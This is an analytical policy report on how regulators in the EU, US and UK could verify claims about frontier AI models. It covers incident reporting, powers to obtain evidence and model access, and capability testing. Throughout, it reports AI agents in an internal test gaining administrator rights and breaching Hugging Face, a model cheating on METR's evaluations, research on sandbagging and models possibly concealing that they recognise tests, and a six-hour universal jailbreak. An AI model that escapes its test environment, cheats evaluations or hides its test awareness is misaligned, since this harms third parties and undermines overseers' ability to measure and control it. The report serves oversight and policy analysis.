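
Short deadlines take engineers away from stopping an incident to write to a regulator. What they write on the second day will be short on detail and partly wrong, and a regulator that acts on a bad report may order the wrong response.

Arnold and Llerena accept much of this. They think a small group of very severe incidents needs a rapid response from the authorities, but that a slower timetable could work for many others, including the Hugging Face breach. Where a fast report would interfere with containing the incident, they propose that the law require only a simple notice that it has happened, followed by a fuller account once the incident is over, or earlier if officials ask.

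Existing rules already let companies report an incident before they have all the facts. SB 53 requires only the date, a "short and plain statement", the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, and the developer can amend its report later. The Code of Practice requires more in a first report: the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response and any recommendation for the authorities. The provider may state that it doesn't yet know some of this, and it can leave the analysis of root causes for later. It then sends updates every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The AI Act's separate reporting duty for AI systems in high-risk uses also allows an incomplete first report, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains.

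The Medicare case suggests that a short notice can be enough to act on. OpenAI's email had five paragraphs, and staff confirmed the weakness within a weekend and two working days of opening it. OpenAI had spent at least 29 days preparing a complete account. An email on 13 August would probably have been vaguer, but it could presumably have named the portal, which was what the agency most needed to know.

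One weakness of the proposal to give less severe incidents more time is that severity is often unclear at the start. The compromised service that OpenAI found on 5 July could easily have been classed as less severe. A bare notice is most useful at this stage, when it takes ten minutes to write and nobody yet knows how bad the incident is.

A more serious objection is that regulators could receive too many notices. If each of the tens of thousands of episodes that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating in September had produced a notice, the few that mattered would have been very hard to find. The Code lets providers group similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest, and Arnold and Llerena suggest allowing companies to combine and anonymise some of their reports. Both measures would help with repetitive minor events, but developers would still need a way to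 recognise the occasional event that should be reported separately.

Companies also have to believe that reporting won't make things worse for them. Arnold and Llerena observe that while reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. The Commission has stated that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to European data protection law, under which companies that report breaches aren't automatically penalized, but doubts that anyone can yet say whether the principle will hold.

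### Before anything has happened

Incident reporting doesn't help regulators check a capability claim about a model that hasn't yet caused an incident, but they do receive some documents about such models. According to ALLAI, signatories of the Code send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before they put it on the market. SB 53 requires large developers to send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. A developer that finds a dangerous capability the day after filing could therefore wait three months to report it and still be on schedule. It might also assess less. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a reporting duty depends on an assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have a reason to skip them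 or do them badly.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* acknowledges that California will need whistleblowers to tell it whether companies are complying with SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law on the same grounds, saying that enforcement will rest on media reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

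The law bars developers from retaliating against staff who make protected disclosures and from adopting policies that prevent such disclosures, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. It also exempts these reports from public records requests. But it protects only employees whose work involves assessing (CalMatters, 2025), managing or addressing (Center for AI Safety) the risk of critical safety incidents. A security responder on call during the 27 June alert might qualify, but an engineer who maintains the training software and happens to see agents trading messages might not. The engineer would have to work out whether the law applied, perhaps with a lawyer, before speaking up.

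Protection is also of limited use if the people who see a warning sign don't recognise it, which may have happened at OpenAI in late May. An employee is more likely to be a good source for a claim that people inside the company are already arguing about, such as whether a model is safe enough to release.

Outsiders are in an even weaker position. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to review their reports, as it does developers'. The form also requires an explanation of why the incident qualifies, and an outsider will rarely know, for example, whether a model deceived its developer. In Europe, signatories of the Code must monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases, and provide clear channels for third parties to report incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious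 Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

In January, *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) reviewed the Commission's draft guidelines on reporting for high-risk systems and found no structured route for users, academics or whistleblowers. There may be time to add one, since WSGR Data Advisor reports that an amending law has postponed the Act's main requirements for those systems. The German wiki is a good argument for doing so, because outside researchers found what OpenAI's monitoring had missed. They could find it because the agents had left 18,000 posts on a website, whereas an internal model that stays on its developer's servers leaves no such public record.

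## Powers to obtain documents, testimony and access to models

The incident reports that regulators receive usually come from the company involved. To check a report, regulators need logs, internal messages, testimony from the people who made the decisions and often access to the model itself. The company under suspicion controls nearly all of this evidence, so how quickly regulators get it depends on what they can demand and how soon they can require a response.

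Until August 2026, the AI Office had to rely on what developers chose to provide. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* cites Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, as saying that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory that month.

### The EU procedure, step by step

The AI Act gives the Commission a series of powers over providers, starting with written questions and ending with fines. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) ranks them among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

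#### Information requests (Article 91)

Article 91 of the Act lets the European Commission ask a provider for the documentation it is required to draw up, and for any additional information needed to assess whether the provider is complying. That is broad enough to include incident logs and internal messages. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for wrong or incomplete answers.

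The Act sets no standard deadline, so the Commission chooses one each time, and it could legally choose two days or two months. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to weigh the company's interests against the need to get on with the investigation. A company can ask for an extension before the deadline passes, and the Commission then considers whether the extra time would harm the investigation.

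Under the same rules, time periods begin on the next working day. The first confirmed breach of Hugging Face was on Saturday 11 July, and the agents' last recorded action there was on Monday 13 July. If the rules had applied then, the time limit for a request sent to OpenAI on Friday 10 July would have started on that Monday.

The Commission can define how a company shares information in real time, or nearly so, through an API (a way for one program to query another). A feed set up before an incident could cut the wait for some evidence from weeks to minutes. The Commission would still have to justify asking for it, and there is no public sign that it has set one up.

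Article 91 applies only to providers and doesn't cover testimony. OpenAI's lawyers can answer the AI Office's questions on the company's behalf, although the company remains responsible if the answers are misleading. The AI Office can't use the article to summon the engineer who was on call. Orrick (2024), a law firm, pointed out that the Act does not directly empower the Commission to interview people, take statements or carry out inspections, whereas the EU's laws on digital markets and online platforms do. The exception is when the Commission takes over the powers of a market surveillance authority, which normally checks products on sale.

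In May, Christoph described a pending amendment that could widen that exception by making the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own models. The office might then be able to inspect a product such as ChatGPT, but an agent in an internal test is not clearly such a product.

Employees can still come forward voluntarily. The AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool and a complaint tool, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Logs may show that OpenAI's staff let the test run continue on 27 June, but an investigator would want to question them to find out what they understood at the time, and the AI Office has to rely on one of them volunteering.

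#### Evaluations (Article 92)

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can also test a model itself after consulting the AI Board, where the member states are represented. It can do this to check compliance when its information requests have brought in too little, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk from the most capable models that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. It doesn't have to request information first when it is investigating a systemic risk.

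The Scientific Panel can prompt an evaluation by issuing a "qualified alert" when it suspects a concrete risk from a model. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The Commission had appointed the panel's 60 independent experts by June 2026, according to its press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

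The access itself can go very deep. Under the European Commission's procedural regulation, it may include:

- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system during a test
- every level of access that the company gives its own employees

The Commission can also set minimum speeds, so that a company can't provide access to a model but make it too slow to test. Employee-level access could be the most useful kind for checking a capability claim, because staff may be able to run versions of the model with fewer safeguards. Testers with only the public version may see the model refuse and learn little about what it can do.

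The Commission may require the company to disable logging of the evaluators' access, to the extent needed to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. A company that could read the evaluators' prompts would learn what the AI Office suspects, and could fix those particular cases before the evaluation ended. But companies also use logs to detect misuse of access to their weights. Without them, the company would have to trust the evaluators' security, which the Commission has to assess before it appoints them.

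The Commission can have outside experts do the testing. The regulation allows it to keep a standing list and pick from it without a further selection procedure, or to appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. Otherwise it would first have to issue a call and review applications, which could easily take longer than the test. The Commission also has to consider any contracts an expert had with the provider during at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but many of the people who know frontier models best have worked with the companies that make them. A provider can object to an expert, though nothing in the regulation suspends the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection.

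#### Required measures (Article 93)

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to "request" three kinds of measures. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and legal representation in the EU (Articles 53 and 54). It can ask for measures that reduce a systemic risk, but only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine.

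Only the risk-reducing measures expressly depend on an evaluation, so the Commission could apparently ask for a recall without evaluating the model, but would have to evaluate it before asking the company to isolate it better during tests. A company that has never released a model has nothing to withdraw or recall, so the relevant power for internal models is the one that depends on an evaluation.

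If a company in talks with the AI Office offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. That may be the quickest way to change a company's practices, provided the company is willing.

#### Fines (Article 101)

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower limit, 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that refuse information or access, but Article 101, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, puts those refusals under the 3% limit. A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently.

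This part of the procedure is slow by design. The European Commission first sends the company its preliminary findings, and its regulation gives the company at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages. The company can ask for access to the file only after the Commission has notified it of the findings. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed, while named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file under confidentiality terms. Those advisers have a week to ask for further disclosure. If the Commission wants to disclose material that its owner calls confidential, the owner has a week to object. If the Commission overrules the objection, it must wait at least another week before disclosing the material.

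The Commission has five years to impose a fine. The period restarts with each information request or similar step, up to ten years in total, not counting time in court.

None of this has to delay the search for evidence. Before it opens proceedings, the Commission can send requests, evaluate models, ask for measures and, in urgent cases, order interim measures. Opening proceedings is formally a step towards a fine, though news reports tend to treat it as the start of the real investigation.

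### How fast the procedure could run

The Act leaves most of the timing to the Commission, so a case could in theory move quickly. Suppose the Scientific Panel issues an alert about a model, and the AI Office takes its full two weeks to respond. The Office consults the Board in two days, gives the company three days to provide access, tests the model for ten days, and then wants the company to isolate it better. Orrick notes that providers have a right to be heard before a measure, except in an emergency. The EU's market surveillance rules, which the Act applies here, set a minimum of ten working days for this. The company then makes the change in a day.

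The total is 44 days, or 30 if the AI Office responds to the alert on the day it arrives. Both figures assume that testing is quick and the company does not argue. Even so, both are far longer than the six days between OpenAI's discovery of a compromised internal service on 5 July and the first breach of Hugging Face. Without the exception for emergencies, the hearing alone would have taken more than six days.

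This procedure could still prevent a second incident or catch a problem before the next model arrives, but it could do little to contain an agent that is already operating.

### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, 22 days after its powers began. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. The Star reported in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) that such requests are a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

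The safety inquiry was smaller than the figure of more than 30 recipients suggests. *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Virkkunen told Euractiv some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security. It describes the requests to more than 30 companies as a separate matter, about copyright. The security questions concerned the theft of models by people or by AI, the access that developers give outside testers, and how they monitor a model after release. Constantin reports that Virkkunen later told the Scientific Panel the requests also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

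According to Euractiv, if a company ignores a request from the Commission, the Commission can send a second one and may fine the company only if it fails to answer that. A developer could therefore delay its answer until the second request, though it would also draw attention to itself.

The requests about the summer's incidents became public on 14 October in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Stanciuc's summary of a Bloomberg report from 4 December, the AI Office wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. The Commission was still assessing the replies when the Bloomberg report appeared.

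After four months with the new powers, the Commission had asked these two companies for documents but had not announced an evaluation of any model or asked for any measure. News of the October requests came 73 days after the powers began, and Bloomberg's report came 51 days later. The deadlines for the replies aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much of those 51 days went to writing the replies and how much to reading them.

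### Whether the Act covers testing at all

The AI Office may also have been moving carefully because it is unclear whether the Act applies. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before they reach the market or enter service. The Act's preamble says the law should support innovation and respect the freedom of science, and it extends the exemption to research aimed at making products.

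On the narrow reading, the Hugging Face intrusion was a testing accident that the Act does not cover. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny. Scannell also thinks it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped during development.

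The Act's definitions support this reading. The AI Office has the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, but the Act's definition of these excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release, as the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of Article 92 shows. If OpenAI's internal research model fell outside that definition, the AI Office could not demand access to it, however dangerous it was.

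The Commission has given several versions of a broader reading, which are not fully consistent. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates globally, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

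In September, however, the Commission told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. That would include testing. An older Commission document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), also suggests that a company cannot always avoid the Act by keeping a model to itself. It explains that a model can count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk.

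These statements allow a distinction between using a model and testing it. A developer that runs an unreleased model every day to write its code has arguably put it into service, while one still measuring what the model can do has arguably not started using it. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, so the Commission would find it harder to argue that they were in use.

Another argument is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. People familiar with the planned proceedings described this argument to Bloomberg, according to Stanciuc. I would guess it is attractive because it can start from the company's obligations for models it already sells.

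OpenAI had released models with systemic risk before July, and some of the agents in the intrusion ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. If the duty to manage that model's risks covers how OpenAI tests it, the exemption for unreleased models is much less of an obstacle.

The narrow reading seems to fit the wording better for the internal research model, and the argument from risk assessment seems to be the Commission's best route for anything already on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, built around when a product goes on sale, and the model that did most of the damage was never put on sale.

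Under the official's version, the Act becomes enforceable only when a model has escaped and affected the EU market, so the AI Office also could not use it to respond to early signs. The office could not have used the Act when OpenAI made its discovery on 5 July, because the law would have begun to apply at about the time of the breach on 11 July. Only the lifecycle reading would have let the office act while it could still have prevented something.

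### What US authorities can demand

The FTC works from consumer protection law, since it has no AI statute. Its main tool is the civil investigative demand, which is much like a subpoena and can require documents, written answers and testimony under oath. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, which can take months.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and on 14 October it demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to press reports that Bot Mutiny summarises. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) adds that the agency reportedly also wanted documents on safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received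 similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026).

The FTC can therefore question individuals under oath about what they knew, which the AI Office mostly can't do. Its powers also have no research exemption. If a company told customers that its tests were secure, the FTC can ask for records of those tests whether or not the model was ever for sale. But the FTC needs a connection to consumers. An employee's warning that an unreleased model could help to build a weapon may involve no deceived customer and no unfair practice, which would leave the FTC little basis to investigate. The FTC also has no specific power, like the one in Article 92, to demand access to a model for testing.

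The FTC had these powers long before July, yet it sent its October demands 85 days after OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for the intrusion. News of the EU requests came on the same day. This suggests that the delay was not mainly due to the EU's powers being new, although there is only one case on each side and the FTC had begun its inquiry over the summer.

The US government depends on a separate arrangement for access to models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, down from an earlier 90. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that a licensing system nevertheless exists in practice, partly because the Commerce Department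 used export controls that same month to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Developers may therefore not feel entirely free to refuse the government access.

In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check what developers have agreed to provide, or what happens if a test finds a dangerous capability a week before a model's planned release.

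The 30 days are also counted back from a model's release date. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, so the government would not have been given access to it under the published terms.

### What depends on consent in the UK

The UK also relies on voluntary access. The AI Security Institute can test models only when developers agree, and it has no power to demand models, logs or testimony. Other British regulators can compel evidence within their own fields. For example, the Data Protection Act 2018 lets the Information Commissioner's Office demand information and inspect how a company handles personal data, but these powers are of little use for investigating a claim about a model's biological weapons capabilities.

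| Authority | Documents | Testimony | Access to models | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Compulsory, with fines | No general power | Compulsory, including weights | Disputed |
| US FTC | Compulsory, through a court if necessary | Compulsory, under oath | No specific power | Yes, if there is a link to consumers |
| US government under the June 2026 order | Voluntary | None | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release | Only those due for release |
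| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | None | Voluntary | If the developer agrees |

Asking a developer for documents or model access can be quicker than compelling it, because nobody has to draft a legal basis or wait for a hearing. A developer that wants its model tested before release also has good reason to hand it over promptly. But after an incident, it may be facing lawsuits, and its lawyers will want to read everything first. If the documents a company volunteers aren't enough, as the AI Office found with OpenAI and Anthropic, a regulator with compulsory powers can demand more, whereas the AI Security Institute lacks those powers and has to rely on further requests.

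### Are the existing powers enough?

A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, Soares reports, and Virkkunen has said that the Commission is ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies comply. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, largely agrees about the law. He told Soares that the AI Office can obtain access to models, test them independently and restrict or recall dangerous ones, but that it needs political backing, resources and expertise to act immediately.

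Others doubt that the powers fit the problem. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute calls the information requests a necessary first step that is "not enough to enforce the AI Act". Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a company threatened with a market restriction can say that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and moved to another. OpenAI had shut down its research model before the AI Office's powers took effect. Pandit would like regulators to specify other measures they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has dealt with the safety problems.

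The Commission has fair reasons to take its time. The intrusion was over, so another week of reading put nobody at Hugging Face in further danger. The procedural regulation entered into force only on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The first case will also set a precedent on the research exemption, and if a court annulled a hurried decision, the AI Office could end up weaker than before. Christoph notes that when the Commission began enforcing its law on online platforms in 2023, it opened proceedings against X within months but issued no fines in the first year. Christoph thinks platforms took their duties more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions.

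That precedent is less reassuring for frontier models, because a developer may have replaced its model more than once after a year of proceedings, while a social network is still much the same service. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the Scientific Panel also warned Virkkunen in October that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might be going unreported. If the panel is right, the danger did not end when OpenAI turned off one model.

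The AI Office probably has the powers it needs to get documents and access within a few weeks if the model has been released and the company cooperates. The Act did not require it to wait until the autumn. It could have sent OpenAI a request for the July logs on Monday 3 August with a deadline later that week, and argued about the exemption if OpenAI refused. New legislation would do little to shorten that part of the delay. It could do more about unreleased models, which the AI Office may have no right to examine until something has escaped, and about witnesses, whom it generally cannot question.

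## Testing whether a claimed capability is real

A regulator with access to a model still has to find out whether the claim about the model is true. Testers have several methods, which take anywhere from an afternoon to most of a year. The fast ones mostly settle narrow questions, such as whether a particular trick gets past a safeguard. Finding out whether a model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon takes far longer.

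### From hours to months

The quickest method is usually to reproduce a demonstration. A researcher who says that a model broke into a test network can hand over the prompts, the software tools and the exact version of the model, and the regulator can repeat the run on a copy of the network. Models are partly random, so one rerun may not be enough. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, the regulator needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

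Expert probing, in which specialists look for weaknesses by hand and adapt to how the model reacts, can also be fast. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

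Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can mark. AISI says a common way to assess a model quickly is to ask it hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. Tests in which an agent works through a long task are slower, mainly because people have to check the results.

METR has skilled people complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's "50% time horizon". A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model will usually finish much sooner.

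METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first set up access and adjust the prompts and tools on a small practice set. They then run each task in the main set six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. In theory the runs take about a day, but the test software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and reviewers have to read the runs in which the model may have cheated.

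CAISI took longer over GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that Hugging Face's investigators used in July. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so it didn't need Z.ai's cooperation. It tested the model's abilities, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its setup worked. The assessment is dated 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, but it quotes a stock market value from 17 July, so CAISI probably finished it at least 31 days after the release.

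In that time, CAISI found that Z.ai had overstated the model's coding ability. Z.ai had placed it between those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it as significantly below that of the older Opus 4.6. CAISI used a private benchmark that Z.ai could not have trained the model on. Developers sometimes have reasons to overstate what a model can do, and public benchmarks make that easier.

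Controlled trials are the slowest method, but they come closest to testing whether a model helps someone do something dangerous. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers let 77 of them use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, and gave the other 76 only the internet. Four people in the first group (5.2%) and five in the second (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

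Despite its apparently clear negative result, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect because so few people finished. The group with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but a small one is still quite possible.

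The laboratory work ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. Studies done on a computer can also take months. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), one group of ten novices worked on written and multiple-choice tasks for two months.

| Method | Example | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert probing | AISI on GPT-5.5's safeguards | 6 hours to a universal jailbreak |
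| A few benchmarks and a simulated network | AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Results 7 days after release |
| Long agent tasks | METR's time horizons | At least 1–2 weeks |
| Broad assessment | CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Report dated 22 days after release, probably finished later |
| Controlled trial | Hong and colleagues | 8 weeks in the laboratory, almost 8 months to publication |

### Two government tests

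The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of its hacking ability on 23 July. Moonshot was still hosting the model itself, which the institutes say limited which tests they could run, and they chose two.

The first was ExploitBench, 41 tasks in which a model has to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%. It never took control of the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. The second was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps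 in one of its ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest US models.

The institutes concluded from a single complete run that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once it has a way in. They could not say whether it would succeed against active defenders, because the simulated network has none.

The assessment appeared four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, so officials could read it before that irreversible step, although neither institute could have stopped the release. The AI Security Institute planned to run fuller tests of Kimi K3, on the same basis as other open-weight models, only after the weights were public.

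AISI had better access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. As Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out, Anthropic gave AISI the model early, and AISI had been running the same kinds of tests since 2023, so it could compare the results directly with those of older models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of short expert-level hacking challenges. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps.

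Mythos Preview failed on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this failure is weak evidence about whether the model can attack industrial systems, because it got stuck in the office computers that lead to the control system.

### Why a failed test proves little

A test can miss a real ability by chance. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, and a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten about 35% of the time. Even if a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which would be enough for an attacker who can try a hundred times.

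Weak elicitation is harder to deal with because running more attempts doesn't fix it. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a short prompt from Z.ai that mostly specified how to lay out the answer. Without the prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. The difference was small and the problems were easy, but the prompt had little to do with mathematics, and a tester without the developer's advice might never have tried it.

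A test result also depends partly on how much computation the testers allow, which they often limit because of cost. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. Six months later, the same model with unchanged weights can do things it could not do in the original test if someone gives it a larger token budget or better software tools.

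People can also fail to get the best answers a model can give. In the biology trial, participants obtained useful step-by-step instructions for some tasks but struggled to get accurate answers on others. An experienced user might have done better. The trial should measure this difficulty if the claim is about novices, but it is a flaw when testing a claim about trained biologists.

A model may also perform differently because it is being tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers sandbagging, in which models underperform on purpose. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026), AISI found that some models can sandbag when a prompt tells them to, but as of January 2026 it had no evidence of a model doing so spontaneously.

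More recent evidence is hard to interpret. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the AI safety group Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to state that it was in a test. The newer model might recognise tests less often, or it might recognise them without saying so. METR saw substantial reasoning about the test environment in the same model, which makes the first explanation less convincing.

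Ruling out a capability used to be easier. In 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, so a regulator could give a model some easy problems, watch it fail, and reasonably conclude that it could not take over a company network. Models now pass the easy problems, so testers have to find harder ones. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. With so few hard tasks, choices in the analysis matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake reduced the results for recent models by up to 20%.

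New tasks take time to prepare. Measuring how long people need for 50 new 32-hour tasks, with two specialists completing each one, would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. Twenty specialists working full time would need four weeks. That is too long to wait after an employee has raised the alarm, so a regulator would need to have the tasks ready in advance.

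### When a success isn't real

A model can also get a good score without having the ability, most often by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal through a shortcut that the task forbids or was not meant to allow. Every model AISI tested for cheating tried it at least sometimes. Asking the model afterwards didn't reliably reveal these attempts, and reading its written reasoning often didn't either. AISI therefore reads the records of its published tests by hand, which it says delays its results.

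METR (2026) ran into this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a version without the usual safeguards, and access to the model's raw reasoning. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard setup, and the time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
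|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Too high to measure reliably |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR did not treat any of the estimates as a sound measurement. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. This is a sensible judgement, but a regulator investigating OpenAI might not want to rely on scores that OpenAI supplied.

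METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR says that these teams checked only for confidential information and that it did not change its conclusions. It still told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

METR published on 26 June and called it a reassuring sign that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour, partly through extensive monitoring of models in internal use. On the same day, two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face, agents in OpenAI's tests gained administrator rights over an internal service. A regulator could not have learned this from METR's capability estimate, even if the estimate was entirely correct.

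#### What a result does to the odds

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, accounts for both kinds of error. Suppose a regulator hears that a model can break into hospital networks and initially thinks there is a 10% chance that this is true. Its test detects the ability in 60% of the models that have it. It also gives a positive result for 5% of the models that lack the ability, because the model cheated or someone marked a run wrongly.

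Imagine 1,000 such cases. In 100 of them the model has the ability, and the test finds it in 60 and misses it in 40. In the other 900 it produces 45 false positives and 855 correct negatives. The regulator sees 105 positive results, of which 60 are real:

P(ability | positive) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.060 / 0.105 ≈ 57%

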